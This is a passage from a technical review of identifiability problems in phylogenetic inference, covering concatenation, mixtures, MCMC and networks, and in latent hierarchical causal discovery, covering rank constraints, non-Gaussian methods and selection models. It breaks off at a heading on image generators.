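Another common approach, concatenation, joins the sequences of all genes end to end and fits a single tree to them by maximum likelihood. Simulations by Kubatko and Degnan (2007) suggested that this could produce the wrong tree. In *Likelihood-based tree reconstruction on a concatenation of alignments can be positively misleading*, Roch and Steel (2014) proved that for some species trees with six species, the probability that maximum likelihood returns the true unrooted topology goes to zero as the number of genes grows, whatever the length of each gene.

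Their proof starts from a caterpillar-shaped species tree with very short branches, so that gene copies usually merge in random order above the root. It also assumes a low mutation rate, at which the likelihood of a tree depends almost entirely on its parsimony score, so the proof only has to count changes. The positions that matter are those at which two species differ from the other four and those at which the species divide three against three. If $\varepsilon$ is the scaled mutation rate, each of the 15 possible groups of two occurs with probability about $\varepsilon/20$, and each of the 10 three-against-three divisions with probability about $\varepsilon/30$.

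On the caterpillar, two of the groups of two and one of the three-against-three divisions need only a single change. On a tree with three pairs of sisters, three groups of two need only a single change, but no three-against-three division does. Some of the remaining patterns need two changes and some need three. In total, the wrong tree needs $\varepsilon/20-\varepsilon/30=\varepsilon/60$ fewer changes per position. This difference is tiny but systematic, so with enough genes it outweighs random variation.

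Roch and Steel cite a proof that concatenation is consistent for three species under a molecular clock. *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent* (2024) finds that parsimony on concatenated genes is inconsistent in a small but non-trivial region of tree space, for rooted trees with five or more species and unrooted trees with six or more.

### Methods that remain consistent

Summary methods estimate a tree for each gene and then combine the trees. Some avoid the anomaly zone by combining small parts of the gene trees. For any three species, the most common gene tree matches the species tree, and the rooted triples together determine the whole species tree. Roch and Steel therefore count this approach as consistent.

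Unrooted quartets work for a similar reason. In the species tree (((AB)C)D), the first merger alone decides how a gene tree divides the four species into pairs. If A and B do not merge in the population they share, A, B and C enter the next one, and the three possible divisions are then equally likely. The division AB|CD therefore has probability $1-\tfrac23e^{-y}$, which is 39.7% at $y=0.1$, against 30.2% for each of the others. The anomalous gene tree ((AB)(CD)) is not a problem here, because it matches the species tree when both are unrooted.

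These guarantees assume that gene trees are correct, or that genes are long enough for errors in the trees to vanish, but real genes are often short. *Long-branch attraction in species tree estimation* (2018) proves that summary methods based on gene-tree topologies can be inconsistent when genes stay short, because long-branch attraction biases the gene trees in the same direction. The paper also notes that concatenation is sometimes more accurate in simulations than the leading summary methods, despite its inconsistency.

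Another option is to model the coalescent and the mutations together. Roch and Steel name two consistent methods that do this. One, by Chifman and Kubatko, tests algebraic relations that the species tree imposes on the sequence data, and the other is the Bayesian program \*BEAST. The correct species tree was identifiable in all the cases described so far, so the failures were due to the particular methods used.

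### Mixtures that exactly imitate another tree

Sometimes the data themselves are ambiguous. Matsen and Steel (2007), in *Phylogenetic mixtures on a single tree can mimic a tree of another topology*, consider data in which every position follows the same tree 12|34 but positions belong to two classes with different edge lengths. This could happen if a biologist joined two genes that evolved at different rates in different lineages. They prove that under the CFN model, such a mixture can have exactly the same distribution as an ordinary process on the tree 13|24. One of their examples has these correlations on its edges:

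| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Inner edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tree, 74.9% of positions | 0.029 | 0.607 | 0.150 | 0.184 | 0.480 |
| True tree, 25.1% of positions | 0.607 | 0.067 | 0.449 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Wrong tree, all positions | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.273 | 0.270 | 0.842 |

The six pairwise correlations and the average product of all four leaf states, coded as +1 and −1, determine the joint distribution of the leaves. In a mixture, each of these seven numbers is the weighted average over the two classes. On an ordinary tree 13|24, the four-way average must equal $\rho_{13}\rho_{24}$, and $\rho_{12}\rho_{34}$ must equal $\rho_{14}\rho_{23}$. The mixture meets both conditions, since the first two quantities are both 0.00204 and the other two are both 0.00145. The quartet test therefore returns the wrong tree with no indication of an error.

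The true siblings 1 and 2 look unrelated because leaf 1 is almost independent of the rest of the tree in most positions, and leaf 2 is in the remaining positions. Matsen and Steel show that every exact imitation needs this pattern. In one pair of siblings, one edge is longer in the first class and the other edge is longer in the second, while in the other pair both edges are longer in the same class.

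A researcher who suspected a mixture and compared models would still choose the wrong tree. The single-process model fits perfectly and has fewer parameters, so likelihood-ratio tests and the usual model selection criteria, AIC and BIC, would all select it.

Exact imitation occurs only at special parameter values, which form a set of measure zero, but near-imitation is not limited to them. Štefankovič and Vigoda (2007), in *Phylogeny of Mixture Models*, found mixtures of two sets of edge lengths on one tree for which maximum likelihood with an unmixed model is inconsistent. Matsen and Steel add that maximum likelihood still favors the wrong tree after small changes to such a mixture, so the misleading mixtures fill a region of positive volume. In most of that region, however, a method that allowed for two classes could in principle find the right tree.

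### When imitation is impossible

Later theorems limit how far this problem extends. In *When Do Phylogenetic Mixture Models Mimic Other Phylogenetic Models?*, Allman, Rhodes and Sullivant (2012) trace the known examples to an excess of parameters. A two-class mixture on a four-taxon tree with two-state characters has 11 parameters (five edge lengths per class and one mixing weight), but its distributions fill only seven dimensions. DNA has four states and therefore far more possible patterns. For a class of four-state models that includes those in common use, the paper proves that a mixture of up to three classes on one tree cannot produce the same distribution as an unmixed process on a different tree. This holds for all parameter values with positive, finite edge lengths.

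Positions may also follow different trees. For two simple DNA models, the Jukes–Cantor and Kimura two-parameter models, the same paper proves that if such a mixture produces the same data distribution as an unmixed process on a fully branching tree, that tree must be one of those in the mixture. The recovered tree is then correct for some positions but misses the other trees.

Even in the two-state model, having only two classes limits how wrong the recovered tree can be. *Mixed-up trees* (Matsen, Mossel and Steel, 2007) proves that a two-class mixture on one tree can match the data only from trees that differ from it by a single nearest-neighbour interchange, a swap of two subtrees across one inner edge. With an unlimited number of classes, mixtures on a star, which has no inner edge, can reproduce the data from a fully branching quartet unless the quartet's inner edge is long compared with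 its leaf edges. A sufficiently flexible flat model can therefore replace a hierarchy, as it can when latent variables may have any number of states.

Knowing which positions belong to the same gene helps recover the true tree. Matsen and Steel consider several genes that share a tree but differ in edge lengths. If analysing each gene separately is more likely to return the true tree than any alternative, by at least some fixed factor, the most common result converges to the true tree as more genes are added. Concatenating the genes rules out this approach because it discards the record of which positions belong to which gene.

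### Bayesian sampling with two competing trees

Bayesian methods estimate the probability of each tree given the data. There are too many trees to evaluate directly, so programs usually take a random walk through them. At each step, the program proposes a small rearrangement of the current tree. If the new tree is more probable, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the program accepts it with a probability equal to the new tree's probability divided by the current tree's. After enough steps, the time the walk spends at each tree is proportional to that tree's probability.

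Mossel and Vigoda (2006), in *Limitations of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian Inference of phylogeny*, analyse data drawn half from one five-leaf tree and half from another. The first tree has the sibling pairs {1,2} and {4,5}, and the second has {1,5} and {2,4}. Edges are short, so in most informative positions one of these four pairs differs from the other three leaves. Each of the two trees explains two of the four patterns with a single change each. Any other tree explains at most one, because sibling pairs in a tree cannot share a leaf and any other two of these four pairs do.

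The two true trees are therefore peaks separated by much less probable trees. The gap in log-probability grows in proportion to the number of positions, so the expected time to cross it grows exponentially in that number. With long sequences, the walk stays near whichever peak it reaches first, and the result looks stable while giving almost all the probability to one tree. The proof covers several standard mutation models and types of rearrangement, and the two trees need not contribute exactly equal shares.

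### Noisy measurements

Measurement error can also change the apparent structure. Suppose five variables form a chain 1–2–3–4–5 in which every edge has a correlation of 0.8, and noise in variable 3 halves all its correlations. Its correlations with 2 and 4 fall to 0.4, while the correlation between 2 and 4 remains 0.64. The Chow–Liu algorithm, which assumes that every variable is observed without error, therefore links 2 directly to 4 and makes 3 a side branch, even with unlimited data.

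Fitting a latent tree, with each measurement as a leaf, avoids this mistake and puts variable 3 back in the middle. Casanellas and colleagues prove that, for any tree, only the arrangement within leaf clusters remains undetermined. A leaf cluster consists of an inner node of the true tree and all the leaves attached to it, and any member could be the one in the centre. If the clusters have $k_1,k_2,\dots$ leaves, there are $(k_1+1)(k_2+1)\cdots$ candidate trees. They all have the same shape, so the data always determine the unlabelled tree.

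*Recoverability Landscape of Tree Structured Markov Random Fields under Symmetric Noise* (Katiyar, Basu and colleagues, 2021) shows that assumptions about the noise can remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose each variable has its own unknown error rate, and an error replaces the variable's value with one drawn uniformly from all $k$ possible values. For a node to be the centre of its cluster, a single error rate must make its neighbours independent given its true value, which means that $k^2$ quadratic equations must have a common solution.

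With two states, the equations have a solution whichever leaf in the cluster is taken as the centre, so the true centre cannot be identified. With more states, the equations may contradict each other for every node but the true centre, depending on the distribution. In fully symmetric models, the ambiguity remains for any number of states $k$, whereas a particular small asymmetry removes it for $k\ge4$ but not for $k=3$. If the noise can take any form, no method can recover more than the leaf clusters.

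### Networks forced onto a tree

When two species hybridise, some of their descendants inherit DNA from both lineages, so no single tree describes their history. Biologists represent such cases with phylogenetic networks, which contain hybrid nodes with two parents. Each stretch of DNA below a hybrid node comes from one parent with probability $\gamma$ and from the other with probability $1-\gamma$.

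Suppose species 1, 4 and 3 branch off in that order along a line of ancestors, and species 2 is a hybrid with 60% of its DNA from a relative of species 1 and 40% from a relative of species 3. Each leaf edge and each of the two steps along the line has a correlation of 0.9 in the two-state model. The product of correlations is then 0.546 for the pairing 12 and 34, 0.523 for 14 and 23, and 0.478 for 13 and 24. On a tree, the two smaller products would be equal, but the quartet test uses only the largest product. It therefore returns 12|34, which leaves out 40% of the hybrid's ancestry.

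The consequences can be more serious when incomplete lineage sorting also occurs. Solís-Lemus (2026), in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*, reviews evidence that ignoring gene flow between species can make species tree estimates inconsistent, make divergence times look too recent, and produce high confidence in a wrong topology. After a rapid series of splits, even a little gene flow can have a large effect. Networks also have anomaly zones. *In the light of deep coalescence* shows that these can occur in balanced networks with four species, although they do not occur in balanced trees of that size.

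### Which networks the data determine

A network's data are often distinguishable from those of any tree. With DNA, three species can be enough. There are three ways to divide the four bases into two pairs, and one can code each division as +1 and −1, with base A always +1. Use a different division for each of the three species, and let $\rho_{123}$ be the average product of the three codes. On a star under the Jukes–Cantor model, $\rho_{123}$ is the product of the three edge correlations, so

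$$\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}\,\rho_{23}=\rho_{123}^2.$$

*On Tree-Network Distinguishability and Full Identifiability of Phylogenetic Networks* (Brits, Holtgrefe and colleagues, 2026) proves that the left side is strictly larger if a cycle connects the three species. Suppose species 3 is an equal mix of two lineages, one beside species 1 and one beside species 2. If each leaf edge has a correlation of 0.9 and the edge between the two attachment points has a correlation of 0.8, the left side is 0.344 and the right side is 0.340. The difference is small, so detecting it takes a lot of data.

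Brits and colleagues use this inequality to show that, under the Jukes–Cantor model, no tree produces the same data as a network, however complex the network is. The only exceptions are networks that differ from a tree only in that some lineages split and merge again without leaving other descendants in between.

Finding the right network is harder than ruling out a tree. Most results concern level-1 networks, in which separate cycles share no edges. Brits and colleagues prove that, under three standard DNA models, such a network can be identified at every allowed parameter value, except for the position of the root and which node is the hybrid in cycles of length three. Earlier theorems had allowed exceptions of measure zero. The usual algebraic equations cannot be used to identify the hybrid node in a cycle of length three. *Semialgebraic Conditions for Identifying Triangles in Phylogenetic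 Networks* (Currie, Englander and colleagues, 2026) uses inequalities to identify it for some parameter values.

These models leave out incomplete lineage sorting. When the coalescent is included, the frequencies of gene trees on four species still generically determine most features of an unrooted level-1 network, according to Solís-Lemus's review. Cycles of length two cannot be detected, and parts of cycles of length three sometimes cannot be either. This is a serious gap because gene flow between sister species is common and creates a cycle of length three. *Identifiability of phylogenetic networks and quintet concordance factors* (2026) examines whether gene trees on five species contain more information. It classifies all five-species level-1 networks without cycles of length two and proves that some structures remain unidentifiable.

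Beyond level 1, most known theorems assume that no hybrid descends from another. In more general networks, a coarser structure can still be recovered. This is the tree of blobs, an unrooted tree formed by shrinking each tangle of connected cycles to a single node. Solís-Lemus reports proofs that gene trees on four species determine it under the coalescent, and that sequence data determine it under two of the simpler DNA models. Biologists can therefore often establish which groups of species are separate even if they cannot reconstruct how the lineages within a tangle are connected.

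### Checks in practice

The most direct check compares the data with what the best tree predicts. A wrong model of mutation can produce a poor likelihood score, and three unequal products in a quartet indicate that no single tree fits. But the mixture in the table above would pass both tests. The support values on published trees don't check the model, since they usually come from resampling the positions and measure only sampling error. In the parsimony example, they would approach 100% for the wrong tree.

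The D-statistic is a popular test for gene flow. Incomplete lineage sorting alone makes the two gene trees that disagree with a three-species tree equally common, at $\tfrac13e^{-t}$ each, so an excess of one suggests hybridisation. Solís-Lemus warns that such tests often flag species that are not hybrids, for example when mutation rates vary or an unsampled lineage contributed DNA. Some alternative tests miss real hybridisation when it involved extinct lineages or happened several times.

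One can look for an anomaly zone by estimating the lengths of the inner branches in coalescent units and comparing them with Degnan and Rosenberg's limits. *Gene flow and an anomaly zone complicate phylogenomic inference* did this for accentors, a family of small birds in which most gene trees supported none of the candidate species trees. Three consecutive short branches fell within the zone. However, the estimates assume that lineage sorting causes all disagreement among gene trees, so errors in the gene trees make branches look shorter than they are.

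Analysing genes separately can reveal mixtures that concatenation hides. Matsen and Steel advise comparing edge lengths as well as topologies across genes, because the classes in their misleading mixtures all share one topology. Separate analysis does not help if the classes are mixed within each gene, as in RNA molecules whose paired and unpaired parts evolve differently. In Bayesian sampling, starting several walks from different trees can reveal competing peaks, but the walks may all reach the same wrong peak and so agree with each other.

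Finally, one can fit a richer model and see whether the result changes, but this can introduce structure that isn't there. Solís-Lemus cites evidence that sequencing errors, errors in gene trees and unmodelled variation in mutation rates can all add false hybridisations to an inferred network. The number of hybridisations can also be too low for technical reasons. A program limited to level-1 networks, whose cycles cannot share edges, may return three hybridisations when the user requested five because it could not fit in any more cycles.

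## Hierarchies that are not trees

Many measured quantities depend on several hidden causes. A pupil's score on a word problem reflects both reading and arithmetic, just as a hybrid species inherits from two lineages. A directed acyclic graph can describe such cases. Its arrows run from causes to effects, a variable may have several parents, and no sequence of arrows leads back to its start. Several paths can join the same two variables, so correlations no longer multiply along a single path, and the distances that determine a tree don't exist. Theorists have found other properties of the data that can replace these distances, but only for graphs that satisfy fairly strict conditions.

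### Patterns that no data can resolve

Suppose pupils take six tests that depend on verbal ability $V$ and numerical ability $N$. The two abilities are independent, all variables are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the abilities have these effects on the scores:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability $V$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
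| Numerical ability $N$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Let $G=(V+N)/\sqrt2$ and $D=(V-N)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. We could call $G$ general ability and $D$ a leaning towards words over numbers. Test 1 depends on them as $0.57G+0.57D$, test 2 as $0.57G-0.57D$, and the other four tests also depend on both. Both pairs give the scores the same distribution, so testing more pupils cannot show which pair of abilities is real.

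Discrete variables have a similar problem. If two yes-or-no latent variables have the same children, we can at best recover from the data four hidden types of case and how common each is. Ignoring how the rows and columns are labelled, there are three ways to arrange the four types in a two-by-two grid. Each arrangement defines a different pair of yes-or-no variables, and all three pairs fit the data if the two variables may depend on each other.

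*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) names shared children as one structure that cannot be identified without further assumptions. It adds that pure children, which are variables with exactly one parent, help with identification. In the example, tests 1 and 4 are pure children of $V$, and tests 2 and 5 are pure children of $N$, whereas $G$ and $D$ have none. An analyst who considers only models with two pure children per latent variable will therefore arrive at $V$ and $N$.

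The other obstacle is triangles, in which $z_1$ influences $z_3$ both directly and through $z_2$. If all three pairwise correlations are 0.5, the equations $z_2=\tfrac12z_1+\text{noise}$ and $z_3=\tfrac13z_1+\tfrac13z_2+\text{noise}$ reproduce them. By symmetry, the same equations work with the variables in any of the other five orders. A fourth latent variable with edges of weight 0.71 to all three also reproduces the correlations, with no arrows among the three. Correlations therefore cannot distinguish a triangle from an extra level of the hierarchy.

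### From the quartet equality to rank

On the tree 12|34, the two smaller products in the quartet test are equal. One can write this as

$$\rho_{13}\rho_{24}-\rho_{14}\rho_{23}=\det\begin{pmatrix}\rho_{13}&\rho_{14}\\\rho_{23}&\rho_{24}\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

The matrix contains the correlations between the leaves on one side of the inner edge and those on the other. In the earlier example with unequal edges, its rows are (0.648, 0.216) and (0.216, 0.072). The second row is a third of the first, so the matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. This happens because leaves 1 and 2 are correlated with leaves 3 and 4 only through one latent variable.

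The same argument works for several latent variables. Let $A$ and $B$ be sets of observed variables that are independent given a set $L$ of $r$ latent variables. In a linear model, their cross-covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_{AB}=U\,\Sigma_{LL}\,W^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $W$ contain the coefficients of $A$ and $B$ on $L$. Since $U$ has only $r$ columns, the rank of the product is at most $r$. For the six tests, the matrix between tests 1, 2, 3 and tests 4, 5, 6 is

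$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0&0.24\\0&0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.24&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is 0.75 times the first plus 0.375 times the second, so the rank is 2. The matrix of tests 1 and 4 against the other four tests has rank 1, because $V$ alone accounts for everything the two groups share. The matrix of tests 3 and 6 against the others has rank 2, because tests 3 and 6 need both abilities.

Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, prove that the rank equals the size of the smallest separating set of latent variables:

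$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{AB})=\min\{|L| : L \text{ d-separates } A \text{ from } B\}.$$

A set of variables d-separates $A$ from $B$ if it blocks every path between them. A collider on a path is a variable with arrows pointing into it from both its neighbours on the path. The set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants.

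This theorem is a special case of a general result that Sullivant and colleagues published in 2010. The theorem requires both sets to have more than $r$ members and assumes rank faithfulness, meaning that every rank constraint in the distribution follows from the graph. An accidental cancellation would violate this assumption. For example, if $z_1$ raises $z_3$ by 0.25 through $z_2$ and lowers it by 0.25 directly, $z_1$ and $z_3$ look unrelated even though two paths connect them. Such cancellations have measure zero in the space of parameters.

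With finite data, a matrix of measured correlations almost never has a determinant of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues therefore use canonical correlations, which are the strongest correlations between weighted sums of the variables in $A$ and weighted sums of those in $B$. The rank is the number of nonzero canonical correlations, and a chi-squared test checks whether the remaining ones are small enough to be sampling noise.

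### Linear hierarchies

Silva and colleagues used quartet equalities in the early 2000s to find latent variables that influence each other. Their method requires each observed variable to have a single latent parent and each latent variable to have at least three observed children. The second requirement excludes higher levels, where a latent variable may have only latent children.

Huang and colleagues allow such levels and also allow several parents. They look for groups of latent variables, because a rank gives only the number of variables that separate two sets. They extend the definition of a pure child to groups, so that a pure child of a group has no parents outside it. A group of $k$ latent variables must have at least $k+1$ pure children and $k+1$ other neighbours, and it must not split into smaller groups that also qualify.

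For a single latent variable, this means two pure children and two other neighbours. In the example, $V$ just qualifies, with tests 1 and 4 as pure children and tests 3 and 6 as other neighbours. The latent nodes of a fully branching tree have only three neighbours, so they don't qualify, but distances still identify such trees. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The search proceeds from the leaves upwards:

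1. Starting with $k=1$, it tests sets of at least $k+1$ variables against all the others.
2. If a set has rank $k$, it adds $k$ latent variables as the parents of that set. In the example, it finds tests 1 and 4, which have the parent $V$, and tests 2 and 5, which have the parent $N$.
3. It merges overlapping sets, puts the new latent variables in place of their children and starts again with $k=1$. If it finds no suitable set, it increases $k$ by one.

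Latent variables have no measured values, but their observed pure descendants can replace them. Huang and colleagues prove that this substitution leaves the rank unchanged, so the correlations of tests 1 and 4 are enough to investigate what lies above $V$. The search sometimes groups variables wrongly. Two further phases correct the groups and determine the direction of some arrows.

The result is a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Graphs in the same class can imply different causal effects. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of three Gaussian variables in a chain $X\to Y\to W$. The graphs $X\leftarrow Y\to W$ and $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow W$ fit the same data equally well, but changing $X$ affects $W$ only in $X\to Y\to W$.

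### Direction from non-Gaussian noise

If the noise is not Gaussian, we can use the data to identify directions that correlations cannot determine. Suppose $L_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and $L_2=L_1+\varepsilon$. Predicting $L_1$ from $L_2$ by linear regression leaves the residual $L_1-\tfrac12L_2=\tfrac12(L_1-\varepsilon)$. This residual is uncorrelated with $L_2$ but depends on it, since it is 0 whenever $L_2$ is 2 or $-2$, and either 1 or $-1$ whenever $L_2$ is 0. Predicting $L_2$ from $L_1$, which is the correct direction, leaves the residual $\varepsilon$, which is independent of $L_1$. If the variables were Gaussian, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both directions.

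The same test works for latent variables if their children stand in for them. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be pure children of $L_1$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ pure children of $L_2$. A method from 2019, which Cai, Gao and Hara (2025), in *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants*, build on, uses the quantity

$$e=X_3-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_3,X_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}\,X_1.$$

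If $L_1$ causes $L_2$, the influence of $L_1$ cancels and $e$ is independent of $X_2$. Exchanging the roles of the two latent variables gives a quantity that is uncorrelated with $X_4$ but not independent of it. The generalised independent noise (GIN) condition extends this test to observed variables with several latent parents.

In 2022, Xie and colleagues used GIN to recover linear hierarchies in which some latent variables have no observed children. Later papers differ on which graphs this result covers. Huang and colleagues write that each variable may have only one parent, whereas Kong and colleagues write that the method can handle triangles, in which one variable has two parents. Kong and colleagues also write that the method requires neighbours as well as pure children.

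*Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (2023) argues that non-Gaussian data should be common, citing Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is. But the sum can still be very close to Gaussian, and Ni warns that a finite sample then carries little information about direction.

Pure children can be hard to find in practice. In a survey, answering one question may influence the answer to the next, so the two answers remain dependent given the latent variable. GIN-based methods may then split one group of questions into several and infer too many latent variables. Cai and colleagues fix this by using higher-order cumulants, which describe a distribution's shape beyond its variances and covariances. Their method allows arrows between observed variables that share a latent parent, but not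 between groups. Each observed variable must have one latent parent, and each latent variable must have at least two children, one of them observed.

### Scoring whole graphs

Methods that test one constraint after another can carry early mistakes into later steps. Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead compare whole graphs in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*. Among all graphs that can produce the observed covariance matrix, they choose the one with the fewest degrees of freedom, meaning the one whose set of possible covariance matrices has the lowest dimension.

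For the six tests, the graph with $V$ and $N$ has 8 arrows and 6 noise variances, so it has 14 degrees of freedom. The graph with $G$ and $D$ has 12 arrows and 6 noise variances, but one of these 18 parameters is redundant because one can rotate two latent variables that have the same children, which leaves 17 degrees of freedom. Both graphs can produce the measured correlations, so the method selects the one with $V$ and $N$, which has fewer degrees of freedom.

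Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the chosen graph forces exactly the same equations on the covariances as the true graph. For Silva's class of models, this determines the graph up to Markov equivalence. For a version of Huang and colleagues' class without triangles, it determines the graph up to Markov equivalence and some additional changes that leave all ranks the same. This version also requires that, if two groups of latent variables share children, the number of shared children plus the number of variables needed to separate the groups is at least the total size of the groups. In the example, $V$ and $N$ share two children and are independent, so no variables are needed to separate them and the condition holds with equality.

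The proofs assume generalised faithfulness, which means that the data satisfy an equation only if the true graph forces it. For real samples, Ng and colleagues use the BIC score, which combines the fit with a penalty on degrees of freedom, although its usual justification does not cover models with latent variables. In simulations from Silva's class with 100 observations, their method had an F1 score of 0.99 for edges (1 means no missing or false edges), compared with 0.50 for Huang and colleagues' method. With 1,000 observations, the scores were 0.99 and 0.93. The exact search lists every graph in the class, so it is practical only for small problems. For Silva's class, a faster version uses continuous optimisation.

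### Nonlinear hierarchies

The rank argument needs expected values that are linear in the latent variables, which is implausible for images. Kong and colleagues replace it with a result about two views of the same hidden cause. Let

$$v_1=g_1(z,s_1),\qquad v_2=g_2(z,s_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are observed, $z$ influences both, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ each influence only one. All of these may have several dimensions, and $s_2$ may depend on $z$. Suppose someone fits a model of this form and it reproduces the joint distribution of the two views. Under the conditions below, the fitted $\hat z$ is then an invertible function of the true $z$. It contains all the information in $z$ and nothing from $s_1$ or $s_2$.

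To see why, suppose the true $z$ depended partly on the fitted $\hat s_1$. Since every component of $z$ influences $v_2$, $\hat s_1$ would also influence $v_2$, but the fitted model has no connection between $\hat s_1$ and $v_2$. The same argument applies to $\hat s_2$ and $v_1$, so $z$ can depend only on $\hat z$. The proof assumes that the influence of $z$ varies enough across its range that such effects don't cancel out. It also assumes that the two views together determine $z$, $s_1$ and $s_2$.

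Applying this to a hierarchy requires these conditions on the graph and the functions:

- Each latent variable has at least two pure children.
- No directed path leads from one sibling to another, where siblings are variables that share a parent. This excludes triangles.
- Every latent variable and every noise term is a differentiable function of all the observed variables together.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. An ancestor's DNA base violates it, because the base stays uncertain even when the bases of all its descendants are known. A star with one continuous latent variable and three noisy leaves, each a single number, also violates it, because three observed numbers cannot determine four independent ones (the latent variable and three noise terms). The condition is more plausible for images, where thousands of pixels may depend on far fewer underlying quantities.

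The procedure takes one observed variable as the first view and all the others as the second, and returns the parents of the first. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are children of $z_2$; $x_7$, $x_8$ and $x_9$ are children of $z_3$; and $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are children of $z_4$, which is itself a child of $z_2$ and $z_3$. The first round finds each of the three latent variables several times, so the procedure merges any two estimates that predict each other.

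Only $z_4$ can replace its children at this point. Since $z_4$ is a child of $z_2$ and $z_3$, putting all three into the working set would create directed paths within it, which the theorem does not allow. In the second round, $z_4$ is the first view, and the method returns a variable that predicts both $z_2$ and $z_3$ although neither of them predicts it. This shows that $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both parents of $z_4$. They can then replace their own children, and the procedure continues upwards.

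Kong and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole graph and each latent variable up to an invertible function. Unlike the rank method, it also determines the direction of every arrow. In a tree, however, one can move the root without changing the distribution of the leaves, so the theorem can hold only if the reversed model breaks one of its conditions. The choice of model class therefore helps determine the directions.

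In simulations of two views, the researchers gave $v_1$ only the positive parts of $z$ and $v_2$ only the negative parts, so neither view alone determined $z$. Their estimates explained 83% to 93% of the variation in $z$. An earlier method, which assumes each view alone determines $z$, explained 67%. In a simulated hierarchy with five observed variables, estimates from variables with the same single parent explained 83% to 86% of each other's variation, and those from variables without a common parent explained 53% to 57%. The researchers separated these groups with a threshold they chose by hand for each experiment.

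Kong and colleagues also analysed about 19,500 responses to a personality questionnaire with six questions on each of five traits. At the first level, the method grouped questions on the same trait, although it left some questions out. At the next level, it linked conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but there is no accepted answer to compare this with. In another test, they cropped handwritten digits in two ways and rotated each crop in two ways, and the method correctly paired the images from the same crop. Kong and colleagues describe the algorithm mainly as a device for the proof and consider it unsuited to large image collections.

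### Discrete hierarchies

For discrete variables, the rank of a table of joint probabilities reflects the number of states of the separating variables. This rank helps with the exceptional edges where the log-determinant distance fails. In the earlier example of a three-state quartet 12|34, two equal rows in a transition matrix put leaf 1 at an infinite distance from the others. A table whose rows index the joint states of leaves 1 and 2, and whose columns index those of leaves 3 and 4, has rank 3. The other two pairings typically give rank 6, so comparing the ranks identifies leaf 2 as the one paired with leaf 1.

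A table of rank 4 could come from one latent variable with four states or from two with two states each. Pure children can distinguish these cases. Suppose $K$ binary latent variables depend on each other in any way, and each has three binary pure children. The children can be split into three groups, each containing one pure child of every latent variable. The latent variables together have $2^K$ states, and so does each group, so the Kruskal ranks typically add up to $3\cdot2^K$, which meets the requirement of at least $2\cdot2^K+2$. Kruskal's theorem then gives the joint distribution of the latent variables, which can be used as data for finding the next level.

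Gu and Dunson's 2023 Bayesian pyramids have several layers of discrete latent variables above discrete data, unlike the 2024 work by Kong, Chen and colleagues on discrete concepts in images. Others have relaxed the restrictions on the graph. According to Kong, Huang and colleagues, a 2021 result by Kivva and colleagues covers any acyclic graph among discrete latent variables and allows nonlinear relationships, but requires every latent variable to have observed children.

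### Selection models: concepts as effects of their parts

In all these hierarchies, high-level variables cause low-level ones. If "bicycle" is the only parent of the wheels, the frame and the handlebars, these parts are independent given that the picture shows a bicycle. A model could then generate a bicycle with its wheels detached from its frame. Preventing this would require adding many arrows between the parts.

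Kong and colleagues, in *Beyond the Black Box*, reverse the arrows. In their selection models, a high-level concept is an effect of its parts:

$$V_l=g(V_{l+1}),$$

where $V_{l+1}$ is the more detailed level. The data contain only cases in which the concept takes certain values, and conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. For example, two independent coin flips become perfectly dependent if one keeps only the cases in which they match. The dependence between the parts of a bicycle could arise in the same way, since most random arrangements of wheels and frames are not bicycles. One can still generate images from the top down, by first choosing a concept and then drawing its parts from their distribution given that concept.

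Kong and colleagues' main condition is sparse connectivity. For each part, there must be a set of higher-level concepts that have only that part in common. Suppose "bicycle" depends on wheels and handlebars, and "cart" depends on wheels and planks. The two share only wheels, so a learner can single wheels out. Singling out handlebars requires another concept that uses them without wheels, such as "jet ski". Kong and colleagues give the example of knights and horses, which a learner will fuse into one concept if the two always appear together.

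The theorem also requires that the image determine the concepts at every level, that the distributions be smooth, and that changing a high-level concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways. Under these conditions, recovery is component-wise, meaning that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true concept, and only the order of the concepts remains arbitrary. The 2023 theorem is weaker because it treats each latent variable as a block, which may mix the features for eyes and nose.

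The proof of this stronger result relies on text paired with the images, so the method doesn't recover a hierarchy from images alone. Different text labels make it possible to identify the block of concepts each label influences, and the overlaps between blocks isolate single concepts. For example, if two labels influence two concepts each and three in total, they have one in common. The recovered concepts then serve as the labels for the next level down.

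Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) also use text labels in *Learning by Analogy*, but they keep the usual causal direction, from high-level concepts to low-level ones. They too prove component-wise recovery, so such recovery doesn't require reversing the arrows.

### Tests on image generators

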